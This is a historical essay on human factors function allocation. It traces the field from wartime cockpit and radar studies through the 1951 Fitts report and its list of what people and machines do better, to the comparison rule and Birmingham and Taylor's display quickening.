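# Function allocation theory and its military origins, from the Fitts list to levels of automation

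## Wartime human engineering and the question of who does what

Function allocation is the process of deciding, when designing a system, which jobs people do, which machines do and which they share. It belongs to human factors engineering, known in Britain as ergonomics, the discipline of fitting equipment and work to people. Most of the early theory came from psychologists who worked for the American and British armed forces in the 1940s and 1950s. They reasoned mainly from the examples of gun sights, cockpits and radar rooms.

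A radar station guarding a coast has to detect aircraft, track them, identify them as friendly or hostile, and report them to whoever commands the guns and fighters. Each of these is a function, which is something the system must accomplish, stated without saying who or what does it. A task is the work that falls to a particular person or machine once designers have assigned the functions. For example, marking each new echo on a plotting board with a grease pencil is a task that exists only because the designers gave tracking to a person. Automation means having a machine carry out all or part of a function that a person did before or could do. A computer could track aircraft by joining successive echoes into a path, either alone or with an operator correcting its mistakes. Function allocation is the choice among such arrangements for every function in the system.

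Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a memoir by one of the field's early graduates, puts the choice between person and machine first among the field's design concerns. In his account, the psychologist starts from the system's goal and works backward to the conditions the system must satisfy. The psychologist must then use theory or simulation to predict whether a machine or a person will meet each condition more reliably and cheaply. Roscoe adds that the choice is seldom all or nothing, because the functions assigned to people usually still need a machine's help, for instance in sensing and displaying information.

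### Why selection and training stopped being enough

Industrial engineers had studied the division of labour long before the war, but they mostly treated the worker as a source of mechanical power. The encyclopedia article *Engineering Psychology* dates the change to the two world wars, when a new class of machines appeared that no longer demanded muscular effort from their operators. A radar operator, for example, had to notice a faint spot of light, judge its position and report it before the information was out of date.

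Psychologists had two established remedies for poor performance, picking better people and training them longer, and the United States began the war with both. In June 1942 the National Defense Research Committee, the civilian body that organised much of the country's weapons research, set up an Applied Psychology Panel, which worked first on aptitude testing and then on training. Selection was useful, since one of the panel's studies found that the best night lookouts at sea were four times as proficient as the worst. But a mass army has to give its equipment to half-trained men who make mistakes, and the panel gradually began to work on the equipment itself. Its chief, Charles Bray, called this "a problem of man and machine in combination". Simpler equipment also lowered the demands on both selection and training, so the three remedies were partly interchangeable.

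Walter Grether, a psychologist who spent the war testing aircrew, gave a blunter account in a memoir reprinted in *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995). He wrote that bombers, fighters and gunners were all far less accurate than their systems should have allowed. The services had tried hard to close the gap through better selection and training of crews, but Grether judged this "not enough". Air Force statistics consistently attributed about 75 per cent of major aircraft accidents to pilot error.

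*Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947), the volume in which the psychologist Paul Fitts collected the Army Air Forces' work on equipment, includes a pilot's description of landing on instruments. Once past the radio beacon, the pilot had a few seconds to lower the landing gear, change the propeller pitch, drop the flaps and make radio calls, all while holding the aircraft on a radio beam. He reckoned that nine times out of ten the wheels and flaps came down all right but the aircraft ended up off the beam. His remedy was a well-trained copilot to take over the other jobs, which divided the work between two people. Fitts, however, concluded from the research of those years that minor design changes frequently improved performance more than months of intensive training or careful screening for aptitude.

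The panel's help tended to come late. The Army and Navy asked it to help antiaircraft gunners only in 1942 and 1943, and a request about aerial gunnery equipment arrived in 1945, after the B-29 bomber had seen combat. Bray wanted psychologists to examine new devices at the blueprint or mock-up stage. Early review matters a good deal for allocation, because once a gun sight is in production, designers can still reshape a knob but will find it very hard to take a whole job away from the gunner.

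### The laboratories and their paymasters

The earliest large programme began in Britain in 1939, when a group at Cambridge University under Frederic Bartlett started work on the design of aircraft and tank equipment. The group became the Applied Psychology Unit, funded by the government's Medical Research Council. Its members included Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick, who studied how people steer and aim, and Norman Mackworth, who studied how well they keep watch. Fitts talked with Bartlett repeatedly in the summer of 1945 and examined the Cambridge apparatus.

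Harvard University's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory worked on speech over noisy aircraft interphones. A separate Harvard project, "Systems Research", studied the combat information centre, the room in a warship where a crew assembles reports from radar and other sources. The Navy's Bureau of Ships sponsored the project and the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for it. After the war it moved to Johns Hopkins University on a contract with the Special Devices Center of the Office of Naval Research. There, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) explained the new field to naval engineering officers in *Lectures on Men and Machines*, and admitted that they had no neat definition of it. They described its subject instead, as a system of people and equipment that has to be studied as an interaction. Their main example was the combat information centre, which receives information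 from many sources, displays it, classifies it and sends it on, much like the radar station above.

The Navy also ran its own group at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where the psychologist Franklin Taylor worked with the engineer Henry Birmingham. The Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force in 1947, invested in Wright Field in Ohio. A directive of 29 May 1945 called for a psychological research unit there, and on 1 July the Psychology Branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory opened under Fitts. In its first year it had 21 officers, 25 enlisted men and 10 civilians. Other projects in the laboratory had spare funds, and Grether recalled being "literally deluged" with transfers. The branch passed much of this money on to universities as research contracts.

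### Pilot error becomes design error

In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, had already shown what such a unit might do when he investigated why pilots of the P-47, B-17 and B-25 kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls in those aircraft were side by side and often identical. C-47 copilots, whose controls were farther apart and worked differently, never made the mistake. According to Roscoe, mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of one control and a wedge to the other, and pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting the wheels by mistake.

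Fitts and Captain Richard Jones then went looking for such cases in bulk. In 1947, as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts, they analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they had gathered through interviews and written reports. A newspaper story of the time gave the Air Force's breakdown:

| Kind of control error | Share of reports |
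|---|---|
| Operating the wrong control | half |
| Moving a control too far, too little or too slowly | nearly a fifth |
| Forgetting to do something | nearly a fifth |
| Moving a control the wrong way, moving it by accident, or being unable to reach it | the rest |

One error in eight came from confusing the controls for the flaps and the wheels. About a fifth involved the engine power controls, which pilots had to operate in a fixed order, though few aircraft had them laid out in that order. The newspaper reported these findings under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, which still blamed the pilots.

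For the companion study, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones interviewed 50 pilots individually with a wire recorder running and another 50 in groups. They also collected 524 printed forms, of which 187 contained a usable story about an instrument. All reports were anonymous. Of the 270 instrument errors, 36 were misreadings of the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The altimeter had three pointers on one dial, and pilots who misread it usually believed they were higher than they were. First pilots, not students, made 125 of the 270 errors. When experienced pilots keep making the same mistake on the same dial, the dial is a more likely cause than the pilots, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should be able to eliminate most such errors.

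This evidence proves somewhat less than its reputation suggests. Fitts and Jones wrote that their study assumed that many so-called pilot errors are really due to the design of instruments, and their method could illustrate that assumption but hardly refute it. They counted only errors that pilots noticed, survived and remembered, and they had no matching count of how often pilots used each control correctly. The flap and wheel story is better evidence in one respect, because somebody changed the equipment and the error went away, though Roscoe was writing half a century later. The classification of control errors has at least lasted. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied it to people driving cars and using computers and found very similar mistakes, while the instrument categories carried over less well.

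### The operator as a servo and as a channel

Reshaping a knob doesn't change which tasks the pilot does. To ask whether a machine should do them instead, the psychologists needed to describe people and machines in the same terms, and they borrowed two such descriptions from engineering.

The first was the feedback loop. Suppose a gunner is following an aircraft. Call the target's position at time *t* r(*t*) and the position of his sight y(*t*). What he sees is the error between them:

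e(*t*) = r(*t*) − y(*t*)

He turns the handwheel to shrink e. That changes y, which changes the error he sees, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call a machine that works this way a servo. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) contrasts it with an "open" system, which acts on its input without feedback on the result. His human example is a patient with tabes dorsalis, a disease that destroys the sense of limb position. The patient can send signals to his arm but has to watch it to learn what it did. Pilots still speak of being "in the loop", and the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses the phrase in this sense, for a pilot whose more or less continuous commands depend on the errors he perceives.

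The model is useful because it accounts for delay. A correction based on an old error can overshoot, and the next one can overshoot the other way. In recordings, people tracking a moving target made about two corrections a second. The psychologist Robert Woodworth had found in 1899 that when people had less than half a second for each movement, they aimed about as accurately with their eyes closed as with them open, because they had no time to use what they saw. A designer who knows this can give part of the loop to the machine. For example, if the handwheel controls how fast the gun turns rather than where it points, a motor supplies the steady motion and the gunner only adjusts it. Fitts thought the engineers' equations were probably still too simple to predict human tracking numerically, and treated them as a qualitative guide.

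The second model came from telephone engineering. A communication channel can pass only so much information in a given time, and in 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the unit of measurement: a choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂N bits, so picking one of eight carries three. Treating a person as a channel means asking how many bits a second can go in at the eyes and come out at the hands. The Cambridge group already had evidence that the limit was low. Vince gave people two signals in quick succession, each calling for a hand movement, and timed both responses. Suppose a person can handle only one signal at a time. If the first response takes R₁ seconds, a second signal that arrives *t* seconds after the first has to wait R₁ − *t* before anything happens to it, and the second reaction should take about

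R₂ = R₀ + (R₁ − *t*)

where R₀ is the reaction time without any wait. When the signals were at least 0.4 second apart, Vince's subjects answered the second in 0.32 second, so that can stand for R₀. At a gap of 0.2 second the first reaction took 0.28 second, which predicts 0.40 for the second, and she measured 0.41. At 0.05 second the prediction is 0.56 and the measurement 0.51.

The fit is good for such a crude rule, but Fitts called the data scanty. Vince recorded a reaction only when the hand began to move in the new direction, so part of the delay may have been the arm finishing its first movement. Fitts was confident of a real blockage only for signals less than a tenth of a second apart. He still adopted the channel idea. In 1954 he measured the difficulty of an aimed movement in bits as log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. Doubling the distance or halving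 the width adds one bit.

Both models let an engineer include the operator in the same calculation as the hardware. Fitts, building on Chapanis and his colleagues, gives a worked example. If the errors of the parts are unrelated, the square of the total error is the sum of their squares. If the machinery contributes a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 and the operator one of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. Perfect machinery would reduce the total to 50, a gain of 2 per cent, while halving the operator's error to 25 would reduce it to about 27. Money spent on the machine's precision is therefore nearly wasted until somebody reduces the operator's error, either by giving him a better display or by giving some of his work to a machine. The formula does not show which of the two to choose.

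Fitts had noted in 1947 that however well a designer fits equipment to people, there are limits to how fast and accurately they can operate it. To go beyond those limits, a designer can add people or machinery. By 1949 researchers studying whole systems were already asking how many operators a system should have and what equipment to put alongside them. Fitts did not think much of this work as psychology. He ranked such problems below the design of displays and controls, and valued the studies mainly for raising questions that could be investigated in the laboratory. In 1951 he edited a report on air traffic control that discussed the division of work between people and machines near its beginning.

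## The 1951 Fitts report and its two lists

The comparison that later writers call the Fitts list takes up less than a page of an 84-page research plan. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised a government board on which psychological studies to fund while engineers designed a new air traffic control system. To plan studies of the system's operators, Fitts and his colleagues needed some idea of what the operators would do, so they compared people with machines to help forecast this.

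### The Board, the contract and the authors

In the late 1940s, American civil and military aircraft shared crowded skies but relied on different aids for landing in bad weather. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran the civil airways, favoured radio beams that the pilot followed on an instrument. The Air Force preferred to have a radar operator on the ground tell the pilot by radio how to steer, which moved the job of working out the correction from the pilot to the operator. Congress pressed for a single system. *All-weather Airways Gains More Ground* (Hotz, 1948) reported in May 1948 that the Commerce and Defense Departments had agreed on a board to develop a billion-dollar common system.

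This became the Air Navigation Development Board, which was to plan research for a "common system" of navigation and traffic control for civil aircraft and for military aircraft on non-tactical flights. The Air Force took part officially from early on. The Air Force Department's *Boards and committees* (1948), a one-page regulation issued that November, dealt with the new Board.

The Board funded the psychologists' report, but the CAA, a civilian agency, signed the contract with the National Academy of Sciences, whose National Research Council had a Committee on Aviation Psychology under Morris Viteles. The Council then contracted with the research foundation of Ohio State University, where Fitts now had his laboratory. Full-scale work began in June 1950. The group visited control centres, interviewed controllers and pilots, and met for ten days in late August to write a first draft. They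 revised it three times before Viteles delivered the report on 14 March 1951.

Fitts was the editor and one of ten authors, all of them psychologists. Walter Grether of the Aero Medical Laboratory and F. C. Frick of the Human Resources Laboratory in Washington worked for the Air Force. The other eight came from six universities and included Alphonse Chapanis and W. R. Garner of Johns Hopkins, who had lectured to naval engineers in 1947. More than 25 other people criticised drafts or contributed material. The critics included Franklin Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory, A. M. Small of the Navy Electronics Laboratory and the young Stanley Roscoe. The authors declined to say who had written which chapter and doubted that anyone could, so the "Fitts list" is a group's work despite its name.

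The report's origins were only partly military. Its authors had learned their methods in wartime and service-funded laboratories, the Defense Department was one of the Board's two parent organizations, and the authors expected Air Force and Navy agencies to help carry out the research they recommended. Fitts had also studied the Berlin airlift of 1948, where he and a colleague concluded that traffic was limited mainly by the pilots' inability to keep their three- or four-minute spacing along the air corridors. But the CAA's contract was civil, and the common system was never meant for combat flying.

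In the Joint Communications-Electronics Committee's *Joint Military Characteristics for an Integrated Air Navigation and Traffic Control System* (1950), military planners complained that the common system as first conceived would not meet some of their needs. They wanted a system that an enemy could neither use nor jam, that would work on aircraft carriers, and that could land two aircraft a minute on each runway, because bombers and fighters would return from long missions with hardly any fuel. The psychologists, writing for a different customer, took safety and efficiency as the two basic requirements of traffic control and measured efficiency largely by how fully a system used its runways.

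### Four roles for the operator

The third chapter, on basic questions in designing the system, begins with four arrangements that differ in how much of the control work people do:

1. **Fully automatic control.** The system has no human operators, and human engineering deals only with producing and maintaining the equipment.
2. **Automatic control with human monitoring.** Machines do the routine work. People watch for trouble, maintain and calibrate the equipment, and take over in an emergency.
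3. **Semi-automatic control.** Machines do most of the work, but people routinely perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, judgment, planning or decision.
4. **Human control with aids.** People size up the situation, make the decisions and issue the directions, much as controllers did in 1950, with better displays, communications and computers to help them.

Fitts and colleagues listed these possibilities to show the range and did not think them all equally feasible or desirable. Each would need different research. For example, psychologists should study how well people detect trouble if the future controller was going to be a monitor, but how to display and communicate information if the controller kept the critical decisions.

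The military planners had already asked for something close to the second arrangement. The Joint Communications-Electronics Committee paper called for completely automatic traffic control, with ground equipment that people could operate by hand when required, and for the fewest and least skilled staff who could do the job. The planners considered automatic features necessary because so many aircraft would have to land quickly in poor visibility. The psychologists started instead from the person left watching the equipment, and came to distrust the arrangement.

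### Why machines should monitor people

A monitor must take over when the equipment fails, and doing that sensibly requires knowing where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before. Because a failure can come at any time, the monitor has to keep this picture constantly up to date. Yet while the equipment works, the monitor has very little to do, and people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. Fitts and colleagues cited Norman Mackworth's watchkeeping experiments at Cambridge for this last point. They concluded that monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work to give someone who must stay alert. They thought it would not be enough for equipment to force the monitor to notice a failure, because the person's immediate reaction might still be far from adequate.

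They drew two design rules from this. People's tasks should keep them active, since activity helps them stay alert, follow the situation and maintain their skill. The tasks should also be interesting in themselves. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that there was no simple set of rules for making a job interesting, but they thought psychologists already knew a good deal that designers could apply.

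The report next considers overload, which it counts in favour of people. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when too many people tried to call at once. According to "informed opinions", human switchboard operators would have put at least some of the calls through. A later chapter recommends testing systems by increasing the load until each one breaks down, because the system that performs slightly better under light traffic may fail completely under heavy traffic while the other still handles some of the load. The report calls it highly problematical whether the telephone example would hold generally. The opinions it cites were only estimates of what human operators would have done.

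The report was much less tentative about fallibility, its last consideration. Machines fail too, but engineers can generally make them carry out a specific function with fewer errors than a person would. The report flatly opposed making human alertness the primary safeguard in air traffic control. Railways had long ago given people the job of moving traffic along and left the job of preventing collisions mainly to automatic machinery. Fitts and his co-authors wanted the same for aircraft, with equipment that would make it impossible for anyone in the air or on the ground to break a basic safety rule. For instance, the machine would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They wrote that "in general machines should monitor humans", knowing that this reversed the usual idea that people should watch over automatic equipment.

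Later writers usually reprinted the eleven statements without this conclusion, although it immediately follows them in the chapter's summary. Omitting it changes the advice considerably. Someone who reads only that people are flexible and good in emergencies might well decide to automate everything routine and keep a person in reserve. The chapter warns against that arrangement a few pages earlier.

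It is harder to tell how sure Fitts and his colleagues were, because they worded the claim in different ways. In the discussion, they present it as a conclusion "based on what we know about human abilities". In the research recommendations, they present it as a hypothesis to be tested in power plants and military lookout posts, where people already worked as monitors. They also noted that people monitored electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might be a more dependable monitor than a machine. Viteles added in his foreword that readers might question the claim and that research could settle the matter.

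The cautious version seems right. Mackworth's work could support the claim that people watch badly over long quiet periods, but it could not establish that a machine would watch better. That depends on whether engineers can specify in advance what the machine should look for, which is easy for two aircraft in one block of space. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the authors' praise of human flexibility, a conflict they did not discuss. Equipment that makes it impossible to break a rule will also stop a controller who has a good reason to break it in an unforeseen emergency.

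### The eleven statements

The comparison follows and answers two questions: what people can do better than machines, and what machines can do better than people. The chapter's summary condenses the answers into eleven statements, six for people and five for machines. The general summary at the start of the report lists six items for each and gives them names of one or two words.

| Statement in the chapter's summary | Name in the opening summary |
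|---|---|
| **People appear to surpass present-day machines in the ability to:** | |
| detect small amounts of light or sound | detection |
| perceive patterns of light or sound | perception |
| improvise and use flexible procedures | improvisation |
| store very large amounts of information for long periods and recall relevant facts when needed | long-term storage |
| reason inductively | induction |
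| exercise judgment | memory |
| **Present-day machines appear to surpass people in the ability to:** | |
| respond quickly to control signals and apply great force smoothly and precisely | speed; power |
| perform repetitive, routine tasks | routinization |
| store information briefly and then erase it completely | short-term storage |
| reason deductively, including computation | deduction |
| do many different things at once | simultaneous operations |

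The opening summary has one more item for machines than the chapter's summary because it lists speed and power separately. Both have six items for people, but the opening summary has "memory" where the chapter has "judgment", and "memory" nearly repeats "long-term storage". The reason for the confusion is in the detailed discussion, which has only five headings for people because it treats judgment and recall together, attributing judgment largely to the ability to pull the right memory out of long-term storage. The discussion therefore has ten headings, the chapter's summary eleven statements and the opening summary twelve items. The authors evidently didn't consider the exact number important.

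### The case for people

Fitts and colleagues warned that some of their claims about human capacity rested on experiment and some were "little better than informed opinions". Their best evidence concerned the senses. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Against a clear sky, it can detect a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick from a quarter of a mile, where the wire's thickness spans less than one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree). The ear can almost hear the random collisions of air molecules, and at low energies it was far more efficient than any microphone of the time. People have this advantage only within the range of wavelengths they can sense. Machines can respond to energy outside that range, as radar does.

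Perceiving patterns means recognising a thing even though the energy reaching the senses is different each time. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and they recognise triangles of endlessly varied shapes. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization, and engineers had built no instrument as versatile. The Fitts report concludes that people can size up a complex situation quickly if the display shows it to them as a picture or a familiar pattern. This human strength therefore depends partly on the equipment, and a controller who gets the same information as columns of figures may not be able to use this strength.

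Fitts and his colleagues argued that people are more flexible than machines. A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, while people in problem-solving experiments tried many different solutions to one problem. As an example, they asked readers to think how many ways that paragraph of the report could have been written. They valued flexibility most in a system that keeps acquiring new techniques, and as insurance against complete breakdown.

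The Fitts report granted that people do not remember everything they see or hear, but they connect what they do retain with what they already know, and can recall it years later when it is relevant. Machines had memories too, but were not very efficient at this sort of selective, long-term storage. Judgment draws on this kind of memory. An experienced controller may handle an unprecedented emergency well because he remembers similar cases that he has seen or heard about. According to the report, a system needs someone who can exercise judgment to the extent that its designers fail to reduce every operation to a logical procedure set in advance.

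Inductive reasoning means forming a new general principle from a mass of observations. The authors gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example, although they thought many of its later refinements had probably come from deduction. They wrote that nobody had yet built a machine that could reason inductively. This is weaker support than the figures for the eye and ear, because it shows only that engineers had not succeeded by 1951 and doesn't measure how well controllers, or anyone else, reason from evidence.

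### The case for machines

Speed is the only item on the machines' list supported by measurements. A person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control in response to a signal, even under ideal conditions, and usually longer at work. In flight tests from 1947, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when using the instruments and 1.35 seconds when looking at the ground. The authors added that an automatic pilot would respond much more quickly.

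That is surely right, but the test doesn't measure pure slowness of response. The pilots, unlike the automatic pilot, had been blindfolded and first had to work out which way up they were. Part of the delay may also have come from the instruments. The report mentions elsewhere that novices read the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt, faster and with fewer errors when it moved in the opposite direction to the standard one. A better instrument might have reduced the 1.55 seconds without handing the flying to a machine. The figure that looks most like a fixed human limit thus depends partly on the equipment, as the wartime studies of altimeters and control knobs had already suggested.

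Fitts and colleagues gave reasons but no figures for machines' advantage in routine work. Machines make fewer mistakes, respond faster and more uniformly, and do not get bored. In computation, a machine can examine all the deductions that follow from a set of starting assumptions, reject the invalid ones and act on the rest, but someone must first build in the assumptions and rules.

The point about short-term storage concerns forgetting as much as remembering. Many jobs require a person to hold some information, use it, and then forget it completely before the next task. People find this difficult, so machines have an advantage because they can erase old information entirely. It is also impossible to be certain that a person has noticed and retained a particular fact, so controllers often asked pilots to confirm that they had understood a critical message.

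The last statement treats the operator as a channel of limited capacity. When a task needs a person's highest intellectual abilities, that person can work effectively on only one problem at a time, and the authors called such a person "essentially a one-channel computer". Thorough practice lets people do several things together, though they may really be switching rapidly between them. The authors saw no way round the limit except to add more people. The statement means that one machine can carry on more separate activities at the same time than one person can, not that machines were cleverer at complicated work, as the phrase "highly complex operations" could suggest.

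### Dividing the work among people

The chapter then discusses how to divide work between pilots and controllers, which later versions of the list leave out. Other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, close to the source of the information. Pilots know about ice on the wings and remaining fuel, so they should make immediate flight decisions. Controllers know about weather and traffic over a wide area, so they should plan and coordinate. The work should also be spread fairly, without overloading anyone.

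The report illustrates overload with a pilot landing on instruments, who has to compare his heading with his deviation from the approach path and decide which way to steer. Either a person or a machine can relieve him of much the same task. A radar operator on the ground can watch the aircraft and tell him what heading and rate of descent to fly, or a computer in the cockpit, such as the "Zero Reader", can indicate from moment to moment how far to bank and pitch.

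It would be hard to choose between these two solutions using the eleven statements. Deciding on a correction to the flight path involves computation, which favours the machine, but the radar operator may notice something odd about the approach and exercise judgment. The choice also depends on how many aircraft carry the computer, how many radar operators are available and what each arrangement costs. The report offered both solutions without ranking them.

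### What the authors set aside

The comparison covers only the machines of 1951. Fitts and colleagues wrote that any list of human advantages must include a warning that nobody can foresee what engineers will build, and both headings use the cautious wording "appear to surpass" and "present-day." They expected people to have "intensive duties" in air traffic control for a good many years, but they did not claim that machines could never match human abilities.

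They also named several matters that a designer must consider and that they did not deal with directly:

- **Cost.** For any fixed sum of money there is probably one combination of people and machines that gives the greatest efficiency. Finding it requires prices as well as psychology.
- **Training.** At most control centres the new boards that displayed the progress of flights prevented the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned less on the job, and the authors thought the CAA might soon have to open special schools.
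- **Loss of skill.** A pilot who relies too heavily on automatic landing may lose the ability to land by hand, and then needs extra training for emergencies.
- **Length of career.** Controllers considered fifteen years a long time to last in the job, and they had few chances of promotion.
- **Maintenance.** People still have to adjust and repair automatic equipment. Mistakes in calibration can have much the same consequences as mistakes in operation, so automation does not get rid of human error.

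These are large omissions for anyone using the list to design something. Loss of skill is a particular problem because an allocation can change the abilities it was based on. A designer might keep the pilot as a backup to the automatic landing equipment because he is skilled at landing, but his skill would then decline because the equipment did all the landings. A comparison made before the equipment went into service would not reveal this decline.

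The psychologist Thomas Gordon, one of the outside critics, had a more general worry, which Viteles quoted in the foreword. Gordon wrote that what a person does is not simply a function of the information that comes in, and that human engineering "must guard against exclusive use of the 'machine' model". Viteles took this to mean that selection, training, morale and supervision would still need research of their own. The objection also applies to the comparison of people and machines, since the list describes both as things that detect, store, compute and respond. The list omits whether a controller cares about the job, although the authors had just argued that an uninteresting job would make the controller inefficient.

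### A guide to research

The comparison was meant to help plan research. Fitts and colleagues called it "a starting point" and wrote that they needed much more specific information before anyone could determine the best division of labour. The chapter ends by recommending research into the relative abilities of people and machines to perform the critical functions of air traffic control, the first of nine research objectives in the report. Fitts and colleagues observed that a decision to develop a machine for some operation usually implies an earlier decision that the machine will do it better, faster or more reliably than a person, but few rules existed for making that earlier decision.

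Fitts and his colleagues wanted answers to three sets of questions. The first was what standard of performance to expect from people on particular traffic control tasks, and how much individuals would differ. The second was how far those tasks would demand unusual ability or long training. The third was how to measure human performance so that it could be meaningfully compared with that of a particular machine. Their eleven statements already made such comparisons, but these were their best general impression, and they admitted that nobody had yet worked out the measurements.

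The authors thought some of the evidence might already exist. Records of how telephone exchanges had behaved during floods, wartime conditions and partial power failures could help test whether people cope with overload better than machines do. They also stated in a footnote that they did not expect research to support their example hypotheses more often than it rejected them.

The division of work was not the report's main concern either. The whole third chapter is seven pages long, while the chapter on visual displays is seventeen, and the report says that the space given to displays directly indicates the weight attached to the subject. When ten of the people involved in the report gave informal opinions on priorities, they ranked displays, the information that operators need, people's capacity for handling information, and the use of existing findings highly. Viteles did not mention the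 relative abilities of people and machines among these areas. Most of the recommended research deliberately did not depend on the operator's future role, so that it would be useful whichever of the four arrangements the engineers chose.

The list's best-known nickname, MABA-MABA, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2014) trace its first appearance to a 1970 paper by Rappaport, with more regular use from the 1980s. The nickname closely follows the two questions in the 1951 chapter but omits "appear to" and "present-day". By 1970, Fitts had come to regret making the list.

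## Allocation by comparison as a design procedure

Engineers designing a radar room had to divide the work at once and could not wait for the research that Fitts and his colleagues recommended in 1951. The report's two headings already suggested giving each job to whichever did it better, the human or the machine. The services were also pressing for findings that designers could use. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Research Reviews* (1954), a Navy working group had found that the service was far from meeting its needs in human engineering. The Navy then set up a Human Engineering Section to get research results into the design of its equipment.

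Textbook and handbook writers, including Chapanis in 1960, produced longer versions of the list as design advice. Fitts and his co-authors had offered the original as a starting point for research, but by the early 1980s Price and Pulliam's *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* described it as a table "to be used in support of decisions about automation".

### The comparison rule

Stated formally, the rule is short. The designer lists the system's functions, numbered 1 to *n*. For each function *i*, the designer estimates how well a person would perform it, Hᵢ, and how well a machine would, Mᵢ. Then:

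- if Hᵢ > Mᵢ, a person performs function *i*
- if Mᵢ > Hᵢ, a machine performs it

The result is a static allocation, which the designer settles in advance and which does not change while the system operates. In the coastal radar station example, with invented scores out of ten, if a person scores 4 at joining echoes into tracks and a computer scores 8, the computer does the tracking, and if the person scores 7 at identifying unfamiliar aircraft and the computer scores 3, the person does the identifying.

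The rule works only if three assumptions hold. One is comparability, meaning that people and machines can be scored on the same functions, using a common scale, and the better performer chosen. Suppose the computer updates a track in a hundredth of a second but loses it whenever two aircraft cross, while a person is slow but doesn't confuse the two. Before scoring either, someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one lost track, and the eleven statements give no guidance on this.

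The functions must also be separable, so that the designer can score them one at a time. But operators identify an aircraft in part by how it has been moving, so the line between tracking and identifying is partly the designer's invention.

Finally, the score for one function must not depend on who performs the others. The operator's 7 for identification presumably came from people who had been plotting the tracks themselves. If the computer takes over the plotting, the operator will know less about each aircraft, and the score may drop. The pilot who loses his landing skill to automatic equipment is another example.

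Independent scores save the designer a lot of work. With ten functions, the rule calls for 20 scores. If a function's scores depend on how the other functions are allocated, the designer has to compare 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete allocations, and picking the better score for each function may not produce the best one.

### The operator as a simple amplifier

At the Naval Research Laboratory, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) arrived at a different principle without comparing people with machines function by function. Their paper, *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, started from evidence that people respond more precisely and less variably when their tasks are simpler, "at least for short periods of activity". They concluded that a control system works best when its mechanical parts leave the operator to act only as a simple amplifier, which multiplies its input by a constant. Such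 an operator sees a marker off centre and moves the control in proportion, without having to anticipate or calculate anything. Roscoe recalled that psychologists had to learn electrical engineering to understand the pair's work, and he considered this a benefit.

Birmingham and Taylor proposed two techniques for simplifying the operator's job, unburdening and quickening. Unburdening relieves the operator of steady work with the control, as a motor can for a gunner. Quickening relieves the operator of having to estimate speed and acceleration.

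Suppose, for example, that an operator has to stop a vehicle at a marked spot. The vehicle is 4 metres short, moving towards the spot at 1 metre a second and accelerating by 3 metres a second every second. An ordinary display shows only the 4-metre error, and an operator who responds in proportion to it keeps pushing forward. At that acceleration the vehicle reaches the spot in one and a third seconds, travelling at 5 metres a second, and overshoots. Skilled operators avoid this by judging speed and acceleration by eye, which amounts to differentiating the signal twice in their heads, and reversing the control early.

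A quickened display does the differentiating for them. As before, let r be the desired position and y the actual one, so that the true error is r − y. Write ẏ for the vehicle's speed and ÿ for its acceleration. The display then shows

q = r − (y + k₁ẏ + k₂ÿ)

where the engineer chooses the constants k₁ and k₂ to suit the vehicle. With k₁ = 2 seconds and k₂ = 1 second squared, the moment just described gives

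q = 4 − (2 × 1) − (1 × 3) = −1

The marker is now past zero, as if the vehicle had already overshot by a metre, so the operator eases the control back while there is still time. The speed term alone would have left the display at 2 and the operator still pushing. IISE's *Z94.9 Human Factors (Ergonomics) Engineering*, an industrial engineers' glossary, describes such a display as indicating where the system will probably go if nobody intervenes.

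For rate estimation, the comparison rule would probably lead to the same design, because people are bad at it and circuits are good at it. The two approaches differ in the job they leave for the operator. Under the comparison rule, the operator gets every function that people do better, however awkward the combination. Birmingham and Taylor decided beforehand that the remaining job should be simple. But an electronic amplifier is a better amplifier than any person, so their principle makes sense only if the system needs a person for some other reason, such as picking out the target. The principle also rests on evidence from short periods of work, and the 1951 report had warned about the effects of dull jobs on people over long periods.

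Quickening also had a drawback that most early experiments missed. Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues (1965), in *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions*, trained ten aircraft company employees, none of whom had flown or done a tracking task before, to cancel out a randomly moving error on a screen. They fitted equations to the men's responses and found that the operators anticipated less as quickening increased, as the Naval Research Laboratory's principle predicts. Yet the system's true error was larger with the quickened display than with the ordinary one. Nearly all previous studies had scored the displayed error, the marker's distance from zero, and by that measure the quickened display was better.

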